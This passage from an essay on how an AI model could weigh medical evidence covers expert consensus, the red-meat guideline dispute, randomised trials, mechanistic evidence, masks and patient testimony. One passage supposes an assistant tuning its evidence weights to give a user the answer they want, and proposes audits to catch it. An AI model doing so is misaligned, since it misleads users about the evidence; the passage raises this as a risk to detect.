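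An assistant could check whether specialists reached their view partly independently, whether they differ enough to catch one another's assumptions, whether they have changed their minds when the evidence changed, and whether they would all gain from the same answer. These checks require some expertise, since an outsider may think two research groups are independent when both are analysing the same survey.

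### Whether an assistant is a novice

Goldman separates the primary questions in a field, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what leading researchers think of it. Someone who knows only the answers to secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. An expert in the strong sense also has many true beliefs about the primary questions and can work out answers to new ones.

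An assistant that can search and read the literature can arguably claim weak expertise in more fields than any person could master. It can follow technical arguments that Goldman's novice could not. But the case for deference rests heavily on the kind of knowledge the assistant lacks. It has treated no patients, and it has no access to unreported failed experiments or to the conversations in which researchers explain why they stopped believing a result.

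This suggests that the assistant can rely on its own reading to report what studies found and who believes what, but should follow Levy's rule before disputing a consensus. It would raise a doubt only when it could name qualified people who share it, and would attribute the doubt to them.

Language models may be bad at counting opinions because they learn from text, where a thousand articles may repeat one press release. A model that doesn't trace a claim to its origin can mistake copies for independent support. Users, in turn, can't judge an assistant's accuracy by its fluency, because it writes as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. Goldman ends by asking what kinds of intermediary might help laypeople replace blind trust in experts with justified belief. An assistant could be such an intermediary if it told users how many specialists agree, how they came to agree and who paid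 for their work.

### Smoking and lung cancer

Scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer without any trial that assigned people to smoke. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung-cancer patients in British hospitals with an equal number of patients who had other diseases. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had done most to introduce randomisation into experiments, objected that some people might have genes that made them both fond of cigarettes and prone to cancer. The design of the studies alone could not rule this out.

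Researchers answered with several kinds of evidence. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959 that if smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer and a hidden trait explained the whole difference, that trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody could find one. Other researchers produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on mice, saw abnormal cells in smokers' airways, and found a lower risk in people who had given up. In 1964 a committee of ten scientists advising the US Surgeon General concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. The tobacco industry could veto candidates for the committee, so it is hard to argue that the members shared an interest in reaching that conclusion.

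This consensus met the conditions well, because researchers had reached the same conclusion from hospital records, long-term studies, animal experiments and tissue samples. This case is weaker evidence that experts should prevail over the ranking, since GRADE would also accept the evidence on smoking. An assistant's answer would also have depended on which experts it deferred to. The historian Robert Proctor has written that as late as 1960 only a third of American doctors believed the case against cigarettes had been established. An assistant that deferred to practising doctors would have hedged instead of giving the clear warning that researchers who had studied the question supported.

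### The red-meat dispute

The two policies conflict more sharply when long trials are impractical and the suspected effect is small. For years, most dietary guidelines had advised people to limit red and processed meat. In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified processed meat as carcinogenic and red meat as probably carcinogenic. On 30 September 2019, the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a guideline from NutriRECS, a group that set out to apply GRADE to nutrition. *Unprocessed red meat and processed meat consumption*, by Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues, suggested that adults keep eating as much of both as they already did.

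The panel had 14 members from seven countries, three of them from outside health care. For each kind of meat, 11 members voted for the suggestion and 3 for a weak recommendation to eat less. The panel called its recommendations weak, GRADE's older term for conditional, and rated the evidence as low certainty. It drew on four systematic reviews of health effects and a fifth on what people value about eating meat. The table gives the main estimates for unprocessed red meat and processed meat. The figures from observational studies are for people who eat three fewer servings a week, and cover only outcomes with a statistically significant difference.

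| Evidence | Size | Estimated effect of eating less |
|---|---|---|
| Trials, red meat | 12 trials, 54,000 people | May have little or no effect |
| Observational, red meat: heart disease, stroke, diabetes | 23 studies, 1.4 million people | 1 to 6 fewer cases per 1,000 over about 11 years |
| Observational, red meat: cancer | 17 studies, 2.2 million people | 7 fewer cancer deaths per 1,000 over a lifetime |
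| Observational, processed meat: heart disease, stroke, diabetes, death | 10 studies, 778,000 people | 1 to 12 fewer cases per 1,000 over about 11 years |
| Observational, processed meat: cancer | 31 studies, 3.5 million people | 1 to 8 fewer cases or deaths per 1,000 over a lifetime |

Johnston and colleagues doubted that meat caused even these small differences. They reasoned that if it did, the association should be stronger in studies of meat itself than in studies of whole diets low in meat. It was weaker, which suggested that other foods or habits were responsible. The test isn't decisive, because meat could do a little harm while other parts of the same diet do more, as the panel acknowledged. The panel judged that most people who knew all this would keep eating meat. It left animal welfare and the environment out of the guideline.

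The American Heart Association and the American Cancer Society objected to the guideline, the Harvard Gazette reported. The fullest scientific reply was *Red and Processed Meats and Health Risks* (Qian, Riddle and colleagues, 2020), whose senior author, Frank Hu, heads nutrition at Harvard's school of public health. Qian and colleagues argued that GRADE suits research on drugs but not on diets. Few people will stick to an assigned diet for decades, and researchers cannot hide what people are eating from them, so almost all evidence on diet and disease starts and remains at low certainty.

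They also objected to particular decisions. Across 14 studies with 669,530 participants, people who ate less processed meat had a 22% lower risk of type 2 diabetes, yet the panel had lowered its rating of this evidence because the studies' results varied. They wrote that in studies this large, statistical tests can detect variation that doesn't matter. The largest trial in the review, the Women's Health Initiative, had tested a low-fat diet, and after three years the two groups differed by only 1.4 servings of meat a week. The panel had left out two trials of Mediterranean-style diets that reduced heart disease. The complaint that this was inconsistent was fair, although those trials also changed many foods at once.

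Qian and colleagues preferred NutriGRADE, a scale that other researchers had adapted for nutrition. It rates the evidence linking meat to diabetes as high quality and the evidence linking meat to earlier death as moderate. These ratings differ from GRADE's partly because NutriGRADE gives extra credit when risk changes by just over 20%, while GRADE requires risk to double or halve.

Guyatt, who chaired the panel, answered some of the critics in *Guyatt*, an interview in The Cancer Letter. Guyatt denied that the panel had favoured trials, saying it had rated them low too and had taken its estimates from the observational studies. It had also given advice rather than declining to do so for lack of trials. Guyatt thought it "presumptuous and paternalistic" to tell people to cut down because of a small, uncertain effect, but conceded that the panel had guessed what most informed people would choose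 and might have guessed wrong.

The panel has the better argument on the ratings. Long trials are hard to run, which is a good reason to act on weaker evidence, but that doesn't remove the confounding. Short trials showing that beans or nuts lower cholesterol help somewhat, though encainide also improved a measurement that doctors expected to predict survival. The critics have a stronger case on what to recommend. A reduction of 5 cases per 1,000 may not persuade one person to give up bacon, but among ten million adults it would mean 50,000 fewer cases. Johnston and colleagues deliberately advised individuals, while most dietary guidelines also serve public health.

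The two sides' interests don't settle which one to trust. *Backlash Over Meat Dietary Recommendations Raises Questions About Corporate Ties* (Rubin, 2020) described how David Katz, founder of the True Health Initiative, and 11 of its members asked the journal to retract the papers before they had appeared. The group's partners included the maker of Quorn, a meat substitute. The journal also had to correct the disclosures of the papers' lead author, which omitted a grant from a Texas A&M research agency for work on dietary fats. The beef industry supplied about 1.5% of that agency's funding. John Sievenpiper, who signed the letter requesting retraction, had co-written one of the panel's reviews. In quotations collected by the True Health Initiative, he complained that the paper's leaders had played up the low certainty instead of findings that supported eating less meat. *Food fight* (Dyer,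 2020) reported that Texas A&M later demanded that Harvard investigate two of the critics.

The dispute was between two groups of experts, as one would expect from Djulbegovic and Guyatt's argument, and neither group was made up of independent thinkers. Many of the critics worked in the field whose methods the panel had questioned, and several of the people who wrote the guideline worked at McMaster, where GRADE's leading developers were based.

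Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Meat and meat products*, a review for the 2023 Nordic recommendations, reported convincing evidence that processed meat increases the risk of colorectal cancer, and probable evidence for unprocessed red meat. The nutrition scientist Christopher Gardner told OPB, in *Too much red meat is linked to a 50% increase* (2023), that long trials of meat-eating "will never be conducted".

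Official advice has changed for other reasons. An expert committee spent 2022 to 2025 preparing new US dietary guidelines, but the government rejected more than half of its recommendations in the version published on 7 January 2026, according to CSPI, a consumer group. One rejected recommendation was to eat more beans and lentils and less red and processed meat, The Vegetarian Resource Group notes. The published version "heavily emphasizes red meat", as Jordan (2026) wrote in *New U.S. Food Guidelines Elevate Protein, Condemn Sugar and Ultra-Processed Foods*. The NutriRECS panel never suggested eating more red meat, so it can't be cited in support of that emphasis. In Australia, a draft of new national guidelines raises the upper limit for red meat while urging people to replace some of it with plant-based products, Beef Central's *Dietary guidelines* (2026) reported in December. An assistant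 that treated official advice as expert consensus would have reversed its answer for Americans in January 2026, although the expert committee had not changed its recommendations.

### Conformity, delay and open disputes

Experts can agree because they all make the same mistake. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices', and that experts are prone to much the same biases. A defender of deference can reply that a field whose members check one another's work does better than they would alone. But checking helps only if the checkers don't share the bias, and Goldman considers a bias across a whole discipline especially hard for outsiders to detect. The reply therefore supports deferring only to a consensus that passes the tests of independence, diversity, responsiveness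 and interest.

Levy thinks patients were rational to defer to doctors, but concedes that for most of history deferring brought them no closer to the truth about treatment. Having been rational may excuse the patients, but it is less reassuring to a developer, who needs the assistant's answers to be right.

Deference also makes an assistant slow to act on new evidence. The US government revises its dietary guidelines every five years, and Australia's draft was its first in more than thirteen years. Studies of how far expert advice has lagged behind trials show that the delay can do serious harm. But waiting has some value, because specialists need time to find the faults in a surprising result. In the meantime, the assistant can give the current advice with its date, mention any newer trial, and report how specialists have responded to it, without overruling anyone.

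Deferring to consensus is hardest in open disputes, such as the one over vaccines in the United States, because there is no consensus to follow. Vickers's 95% threshold excludes many of the questions people argue about most. Defenders can point out that rival experts often agree on more than their dispute suggests. Gardner told KQED that on diet there is "a lot more agreement out there than people think". Guyatt and Hu's group both accepted that people who eat more red and processed meat have somewhat more disease, and that no long trial has tested whether eating less would protect them. An assistant could present those points as agreed and then explain the disagreement about cause and advice. It would have to assess each side's reasons itself to say which has the better case.

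## The case for weighing all the evidence, including mechanisms

An assistant judging which group of experts has the better case needs a way to combine different kinds of evidence. It could weigh trials, observational studies, laboratory work and expert opinion together, giving each item as much weight as it deserves on the question at hand. Philosophers who favour this policy agree with the founders of evidence-based medicine that doctors should act on the best evidence, but they deny that anyone can identify that evidence by looking first at the type of study.

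### What random assignment guarantees

Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the groups in a single trial are alike, because chance can put more of the frail patients in one group. The philosopher of science John Worrall made this point in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), in response to the claim, often found in textbooks, that randomization balances every factor, known or unknown. The list of factors that might matter is also endless, so some factor will probably be uneven even if each one is unlikely to be. With 100 unrelated factors, each with a 5% chance of a marked imbalance, the chance of at least one such imbalance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

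Worrall reviewed the usual arguments for randomising and accepted one, that random assignment stops doctors from choosing who gets a new drug, when they could steer the most promising patients towards it. But Worrall thought any other method of taking the choice away from doctors would work as well. Researchers should control for every explanation that background knowledge makes plausible, and a non-randomised study that does this deserves more respect than its place in the rankings implies.

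In *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, the statistician Stephen Senn (2012) replied that a trial doesn't need balanced groups, and explained why with two dice. A forecaster has to give the probability that a red die and a black die will total 10. Three of the 36 combinations do, so the answer is 1/12. If the forecaster sees the red die first, the answer becomes 0 when it shows 3 or less and 1/6 when it shows 4 or more. If someone rolls the red die but hides it, the right answer is still 1/12.

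The red die stands for the patients' characteristics and the black die for the treatment. Researchers must account for the characteristics they have measured, just as the forecaster must use a visible die. For characteristics they haven't measured, they need only the probability of each possible imbalance, which random assignment provides. The margin of error around a trial's result already allows for uneven groups. The 99% figure is therefore correct but doesn't undermine trials, because only the combined effect of all the imbalances can make a trial misleading, and many of them bias the result in opposite directions. Maziarz traces Worrall's mistake to an idea of balance that predates statistics.

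La Caze, Djulbegovic and Senn (2011), in *What does randomisation achieve?*, added that observational studies can't eliminate confounding by indication, which arises when doctors choose a treatment because of how they expect the patient to fare. A doctor may notice that a patient looks unwell in ways no medical record captures. Other defenders of trials say that medicine knows enough about the causes of disease to dismiss most of Worrall's endless list. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of mechanisms to defend trials.

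Worrall has a better case against discounting evidence from outside randomised trials. In the 1970s, more than 80% of newborns died if they had persistent pulmonary hypertension, a failure of blood to flow through the lungs. A team in Michigan began treating these newborns with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and fewer than 20% died. The team expected colleagues to ignore these results without a randomised trial, so it ran one designed to give fewer babies the worse treatment. Researchers drew a ball from an urn to choose each baby's treatment, and after each result they added a ball for whichever treatment looked better. All eleven babies who received ECMO lived, and the one who received standard care died. Critics objected that a comparison group of one baby was too small to prove anything.

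Worrall thought the earlier babies were a good enough comparison. Later trials partly support this view. In a British trial published in 1996, 30 of 93 babies assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to standard care. ECMO did save lives, as the Michigan team believed, but it reduced deaths by 26 percentage points, while the historical comparison had suggested more than 60. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the British trial also took babies with other conditions. In 1985, an assistant that weighed all the evidence could have said that ECMO very probably saved lives, but it would have needed the later trials to say how many.

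### Types of study and actual studies

In *Down with the Hierarchies*, Stegenga (2013) argued that medicine should abandon evidence rankings altogether. A ranking compares types of study, but doctors have to rely on particular studies, which may lack the strengths of their type. Stegenga's example is RECORD, a trial that GlaxoSmithKline ran to test whether its diabetes drug rosiglitazone was safe for the heart. The company counted hospital stays and deaths from any cardiovascular cause, probably including many unrelated to the drug, and this made any harm harder to see. The participants were also unusually healthy. Their heart-attack rate was about 40% of the rate among similar people outside the trial. Poor trials are common. In a review of 107 trials of one treatment, 85% left it unclear whether staff could have known which treatment the next patient would get.

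Rankings also fit some questions better than others. Researchers usually design trials to detect benefits, and most serious harms emerge from doctors' and patients' reports after a drug is on sale. Finally, a ranking includes no method for combining studies of different types, and its users often read only the trials.

These objections succeed against the 1979 ranking but are weaker against GRADE, whose raters mark down flawed trials and judge each harm separately from each benefit. Stegenga replied that a system with several criteria is no longer a hierarchy but a scoring scheme, and a crude one, because each criterion can shift the rating by only one or two levels. Questionnaires with up to 35 items record more about each study, but Stegenga later reported that their raters agree poorly with one another and that different questionnaires produce different ratings of the same study. The extra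 detail is no improvement if it depends on who is rating. The critique applies best to an assistant that checks only whether a study is described as randomised.

In *Two Dogmas of Evidence Hierarchies*, Blunt objects that GRADE, like older rankings, relies on trials that measure average effects well but may not show how an individual patient will respond. Suppose one drug makes 20 patients in 100 better and harms nobody, and another makes 35 better and 15 worse. A trial that reports only net improvement gives the same result for both. A doctor who applies the average to everyone assumes that patients respond alike, and Blunt says this assumption needs evidence too.

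Biological evidence sometimes shows which patients will respond differently from the average. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading*, cites tamoxifen, which acts on the oestrogen receptor in breast tumours. Some tumours lack the receptor, so a trial that ignored this would underestimate the drug's benefit for patients whose tumours have it and overestimate the benefit for the rest. Defenders of averages can reply that researchers have often claimed to find a group that responds especially well, only for a later trial to show that the difference was due to chance. An assistant should therefore give the average result unless tested evidence, as with tamoxifen, shows that the user belongs to a group that differs.

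Blunt also complains that raters appraise evidence in isolation from what else is known. If a small trial finds that a homeopathic remedy works, GRADE's raters start with the same high rating they would give a trial of an antibiotic, even if the remedy is so dilute that no molecule of the ingredient remains. Most scientists would distrust the trial because of what they know about chemistry.

### Correlation and mechanism

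In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish that a treatment causes an outcome, one normally needs evidence that the two are correlated and evidence that some mechanism links them. This is now called the Russo–Williamson thesis. A correlation could come from confounding, bias, chance, or the outcome causing the treatment, and evidence of a mechanism helps rule these out. A mechanism could be too weak to matter, or other processes in the body could cancel it out, so evidence of a correlation is needed too.

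The thesis led to a programme called EBM+, whose supporters want reviewers to appraise mechanistic studies as carefully as trials. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, including Williamson, explain how this would work in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (2026). Reviewers state the proposed mechanism as a chain of specific steps, collect the studies that test each step, and judge their risk of bias. They then decide separately whether there is a correlation, whether there is a mechanism that could account for its size, and whether the two together establish the cause.

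Taken strictly, the thesis would have stopped doctors from acting on some very good evidence. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the monthly death rate fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because he couldn't explain the effect in terms they accepted. Supporters of the thesis can say that it requires evidence only that some mechanism exists, not evidence of how it works, and that a good enough comparison can provide this evidence by ruling out the alternatives. On this reading, doctors could have acted on Semmelweis's results. But a large, well-run trial can then satisfy both halves of the thesis by itself, so mechanistic studies matter mainly when the trials are weak, absent or contradictory.

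Many cases support Howick's objection that known mechanisms are incomplete and behave unexpectedly, including bloodletting, the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and the heart drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. A recent example is aducanumab, which the FDA approved in 2021 largely because it cleared the brain of a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. The evidence that it helped patients was weak, and its maker later abandoned it. Pluralists reply that in such cases people relied on a mechanism without showing that the treatment was correlated with the outcome that mattered. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* argues more generally that evidence of mechanisms can support a treatment when reviewers consider it alongside comparative studies.

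Mechanistic evidence also varies in quality. In early 2020, hydroxychloroquine stopped the Covid-19 virus in monkey kidney cells, and doctors around the world prescribed it. In the British RECOVERY trial, 27% of hospital patients assigned to the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% on usual care. Other laboratories found that the drug didn't stop the virus in human lung cells, which the virus enters by a different route. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* attributes similar failures to weak mechanistic evidence and to testing too many hypotheses at once.

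Greenhalgh, who works with Williamson on a related project, thinks EBM+ is right about mechanisms but wrong to appraise them separately, because researchers rely on them when they design a trial. The trial that showed folic acid prevents spina bifida and related defects gave women the vitamin before conception. The tube that becomes the spinal cord closes by about day 28 of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. A trial that started the vitamin at the first antenatal visit would have found no effect however many women it enrolled, but a reader who checked only for randomisation and blinding would have rated it highly.

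Several large trials of vitamin D found little benefit, but most of their participants already had enough of it. If extra vitamin D helps only people who are deficient, these trials were unlikely to detect the benefit. Raters using GRADE could mark the trials down for indirectness, but only if they knew enough biology to notice the problem. But people can explain away almost any disappointing result by saying that the dose or the patients were wrong. Such an explanation is worth taking seriously when its supporters name a trial that could refute it, which in this case would be a trial in deficient people. Greenhalgh concedes that reviewers still have no accepted way to choose between rival mechanisms that sound equally plausible.

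### A worked example

An assistant can weigh trial results with the same kind of ratio that Goldman used for experts' opinions, a method known as Bayes' rule.

Suppose specialists agree that a treatment works, and their agreement raises even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, as in the earlier example. Then a trial finds no significant effect. How much this matters depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. A trial with 80% power would find no significant effect 20% of the time if the treatment works and 95% of the time if it doesn't, a ratio of about 0.21 (0.20 ÷ 0.95). With 30% power, those figures would be 70% and 95%, a ratio of about 0.74 (0.70 ÷ 0.95).

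| Evidence | Odds that it works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Specialists agree | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| They agree, then a trial with 80% power finds nothing | 0.84 to 1 | 46% |
| They agree, then a trial with 30% power finds nothing | 2.9 to 1 | 75% |

The calculation gives the strong trial's null result a large effect and the weak trial's very little. An assistant that always put trials above expert opinion would treat either result as a reason to drop the specialists' view, while one that always deferred to the specialists would stay at 80%.

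A known mechanism, or the lack of one, can inform our estimate of how likely a treatment is to work before we see trial results. Suppose we give a homeopathic remedy a 1% chance of working, based on chemistry. A significant result from a trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. This raises the probability to only about 14%, so the result is still much more likely to be a false positive.

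The calculation in the table assumes that the specialists formed their view before the trial. If they had read the trial, weighed it properly and still put the odds at 4 to 1, those odds would already account for its null result. An assistant that multiplied them by 0.21 would count the trial twice and report 46% instead of the correct 80%. But if the specialists' guideline is older than the trial, or they would have said the same whatever it found, 80% is too high.

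By the same arithmetic, specialists who remain at 4 to 1 after a strong null trial need other evidence that favours the treatment by 19 to 1, because 19 × 0.21 is about 4. They should be able to name evidence that strong. The assistant should stay near 80% if a specialist society can point to other large trials or to a fault in this one, but it has reason to move towards 46% if the society can only restate its advice.

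### The dispute over masks

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments required people to wear masks in public. In the Cochrane review *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues (2023) pooled randomised trials comparing medical masks with no masks in the community. They reported risk ratios, where 1 means no difference and 0.9 means 10% fewer cases. The ratio was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09) for flu-like or Covid-like illness, based on nine trials with 276,917 participants, and 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) for laboratory-confirmed infections, based on six trials with 13,919 participants. They rated both findings as moderate certainty and concluded that masks probably make little or no difference. *Face masks to prevent transmission of respiratory infections*, another pooled analysis, found almost the same average,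 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11).

Tom Jefferson, lead author of the Cochrane review, told an interviewer there was "just no evidence" that masks make any difference, and newspaper columnists announced that masks don't work. In March 2023 Karla Soares-Weiser, the Cochrane Library's editor-in-chief, called that reading inaccurate and misleading. She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and that its "results were inconclusive", Scientific American reported. Cochrane left the review unchanged, according to a June 2024 post on Trust the Evidence, a newsletter that takes the authors' side.

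The editor's reading fits the data on confirmed infections better. If 100 people in 1,000 would catch the virus without masks, an interval from 0.72 to 1.42 allows for anything from 28 fewer cases to 42 more. The method that GRADE's developers applied to the vasculitis drugs lowers certainty by two levels when an interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so the reviewers should have written "may" instead of "probably". Saying "masks don't work" meant treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no benefit. For illness diagnosed without a laboratory test, the interval is narrower and is evidence against a large benefit from the kind of mask promotion these trials tested.

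Most of the trials studied influenza or similar illnesses before the pandemic. Only two tested masks against Covid-19. In the Danish one, 42 of 2,392 people advised to wear masks became infected, compared with 53 of 2,470 who were not. The result was too imprecise to be conclusive, and the trial couldn't show whether masks protect people other than the wearer.

The larger trial took place in rural Bangladesh, where Jason Abaluck of Yale and colleagues randomly assigned half of 600 villages to receive free masks and several weeks of encouragement to wear them. This raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%. The researchers asked 342,183 adults about symptoms and took blood from many of those who reported them. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood test were about 9% less common in the mask villages. The reduction was 11% where villagers received surgical masks, and the result for cloth masks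 was too uncertain to show a benefit.

Supporters of masks argued that the 11% reduction came with fewer than half the villagers complying, so the effect would be larger if everyone wore one. Critics noted that the villagers and the staff knew who had masks, that people in the mask villages also kept further apart, and that infections counted only if someone reported symptoms. Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht reanalysed the data and found that staff had enrolled more people in the mask villages. The raw counts were 1,086 infections in the mask villages and 1,106 in the others, so the estimated benefit came largely from dividing by a larger population. Adjusting for population could be fair, but the difference in enrolment could also mean that staff recruited differently once they knew which villages had masks.

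Laboratory studies make it plausible that masks help. The virus that causes COVID-19 can stay infectious in the air for hours, and masks catch some of the particles that carry it. In Hong Kong, Nancy Leung and colleagues collected the breath of people with seasonal coronaviruses. They found virus in fine airborne particles from 4 of 10 people without a mask and none of 11 with a surgical mask. But surgical masks leak at the edges, and people take them off to eat and when they are at home, where many infections happen. The laboratory results therefore don't show how many infections a public mask campaign would prevent.

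Jones and colleagues consider masks a good case for the pluralist method. Two of them had already used it to assess mask mandates. They split the proposed mechanism into two steps: mandates make more people wear masks, and wearing masks reduces transmission. For the first, they cited surveys and a US study of 109,999 people that associated local mandates with three times as much mask-wearing. For the second, they cited laboratory work and *Effectiveness of face masks for reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, which found a benefit in 4 trials and 71 observational studies. Comparisons between American states and between 188 countries also associated mandates with fewer infections. They concluded it was "established" that mandates reduce symptomatic infections, hospital stays and deaths. Jones and colleagues also cite Greenhalgh's argument that waiting for trials may have cost many lives.

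That verdict is too strong. Most of the 71 observational studies had a critical risk of bias, largely because they didn't separate the effect of masks from that of other precautions that began at the same time. Agreement among studies with this fault doesn't rule out the other precautions as the explanation. The reviewers also used evidence for a mechanism to strengthen the case for a correlation, then used the correlation to strengthen the case for the mechanism, which risks counting the same evidence twice, as in the worked example. They also acknowledge that they didn't search for studies systematically.

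*Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness* presents the sceptics' case that randomised trials mostly found little or no effect and that Cochrane reviews are the benchmark for such questions. The sceptics are right that a large effect of promoting masks should have been easier to find. Their claim that masks do nothing has much less support, especially for close-fitting respirators, which the Cochrane review compared mainly with surgical masks.

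An assistant could tell a user that a well-fitted respirator filters out most virus-carrying particles, that encouraging a community to wear surgical masks may modestly reduce infections, and that the effect of mask mandates is uncertain. These claims rest on different evidence, but most of the public argument did not distinguish between them.

### From a trial to a policy

A government that makes an intervention a legal requirement needs to know that it will work where the requirement applies, and the ranking of evidence was not built to solve that problem. A trial can show that an intervention works somewhere, but Nancy Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, argues that using trials to predict what will happen in practice requires a series of strong further assumptions.

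Starting in 1985, Tennessee randomly assigned more than 11,000 young pupils in about 80 schools to classes of either 13 to 17 or 22 to 25. Pupils in the small classes scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In 1996 California began paying schools $650 a year for each early-grade pupil in a class of 20 or fewer. Classes had previously had nearly 30 pupils. The programme cost more than $1 billion a year, and its official evaluators found small gains at best.

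Tennessee ran its trial of small classes in schools with enough rooms and qualified teachers. California cut class sizes almost everywhere at once, so it had to hire thousands of new teachers. Within two years, the share of early-grade teachers without full credentials had risen from under 2% to more than 12%, and schools had turned libraries and music rooms into classrooms. The economists Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin estimated that smaller classes did help California's pupils, but that inexperienced teachers cancelled out much of the gain in some schools. California's reduced classes were also larger than Tennessee's.

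Raters would have been right to rank the Tennessee trial highly as evidence about Tennessee. To predict the result in California, officials also needed to know how small classes help, what else has to be in place, and whether California had it. GRADE's raters can mark evidence down for indirectness, but that only lowers their confidence and doesn't help them predict what will happen. Drug trial results usually transfer better than school policy results because human bodies differ less than school systems. Masks are somewhere in between. The filter works the same way everywhere, but the results of a campaign in villages where 13% of people wore masks are a poor guide to a city where most people already do.

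### Can the weigher reach any conclusion?

Anyone allowed to weigh all the evidence can adjust the weights until they get the answer they prefer. In the worked example, the treatment still had a 46% chance of working after the strong null trial because the specialists' agreement multiplied the odds by 4. Multiplying by 2 instead gives a 30% chance, and multiplying by 10 gives 68%. Nobody has measured the right multiplier, so an assistant that wanted to please a user could choose one that gave the answer the user wanted.

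Howick fears that EBM+ would help drug companies in the same way, because they could use a promising mechanism to make up for disappointing trials. The philosophers Mattia Andreoletti and David Teira compare rules, such as approving a drug after two positive trials, with standards that call for judgement, which are easier to manipulate.

Jones and colleagues answer by pointing to the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the World Health Organization body that classified red and processed meat. The agency searches for studies and invites the public to submit others. Separate groups of specialists then judge the evidence from people, from animals and on mechanisms, using set terms such as "limited" and "sufficient". Outsiders can attend the meetings, and the agency publishes the specialists' interests in advance. The agency uses a fixed table to convert the judgements into a classification.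 Limited evidence in people, for example, can lead to the highest category if the animal and mechanistic evidence is strong enough. The specialists still use judgement, but they can't decide at the end how much the mechanisms should count.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) rated red meat as probably carcinogenic based on limited evidence in people and strong mechanistic evidence. NutriRECS, which used GRADE, did not give mechanistic evidence such a role. The two bodies also asked different questions. IARC classifies whether something can cause cancer at all, while the NutriRECS panel asked how much difference eating less red meat would make.

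Defenders of weighing all the evidence can add that formal hierarchies also leave room for judgement, as the poor agreement between some pairs of GRADE raters showed. However, GRADE limits how far any one judgement can move a rating.

A developer could borrow the agency's method by having an assistant set the weights before it sees the results. When asked about a new trial, the assistant would record how much a null result from a trial of that size should lower its confidence, then read the results. Auditors could give it pairs of questions with the same kind of evidence but opposite results, and check that it discounted a weak study equally in both. This would catch an assistant that changes its weights to suit an answer, but it wouldn't show that the weights were right. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that pluralists have yet to show, over a range of cases, that their reviews are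 more reliable than orthodox ones.

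## The case for giving patients' testimony its own weight

Pluralists add laboratory work and observational studies to trials, but researchers still collect nearly all of that evidence. An assistant could also give weight to what patients report about a treatment, even when it conflicts with trials and specialist opinion. Defenders of this policy argue that patients notice things nobody set out to measure. They needn't claim that patients measure a treatment's average effect better than a trial does.

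### What patients can and can't establish

Trials can miss harms that researchers didn't think to ask about. In a Spanish study of antidepressants published in 1997, 14% of patients mentioned sexual problems unprompted, but 58% reported them when doctors asked directly. Researchers may also measure something that matters little to patients. For example, a fatigue score can improve by a few points in someone who still can't work. Trials also exclude some patients. The largest trial of exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome excluded anyone who couldn't attend hospital, so its results don't show how exercise affects people who rarely leave their beds. The only evidence about those patients may be their own reports.

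Patients' testimony is weaker evidence of what caused a change in their health. People with a fluctuating illness tend to start treatment when they feel worst, so some would improve afterwards whatever they took. One person's experience can occasionally establish a cause. If a rash appears each time someone takes a drug and clears each time they stop, coincidence is a poor explanation. But few reports have that pattern, and a treatment that does slow, lasting harm can't produce it.

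### Testimonial injustice

Some philosophers think doctors undervalue patients' reports out of prejudice, which is a worse reason than caution about causes. Miranda Fricker introduced the idea of epistemic injustice, defined as "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower" (quoted in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*). One form is testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* includes Fricker's example of a white police officer who stops a Black driver and, out of racial prejudice, doesn't believe that the driver owns the car.

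Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that ill people are especially vulnerable to this. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Epistemic solidarity in medicine and healthcare*, they describe a stereotype of patients as "cognitively unreliable, emotionally compromised, or existentially unstable". Fricker's other form, hermeneutical injustice, arises when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their experience. According to *Patient-Made Knowledge Networks* (2026), a study of online accounts of long COVID, patients had no common language for their illness until that term appeared. Women in particular reported that doctors put their symptoms down to anxiety or depression.

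These are good reasons to examine one's doubts, but they don't amount to a rule of evidence. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* acknowledges that a speaker may deserve low credibility, as a known liar does. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* adds that doctors can't diagnose anyone without reliable generalisations about patients. Also, to show that a listener gave a report too little credibility, one must already know how much it deserved, which is what a rule of evidence has to supply. A doctor who doubts a patient's claim that a supplement cured their back pain does the patient no injustice if the doctor would doubt the same claim from a healthy colleague just as much.

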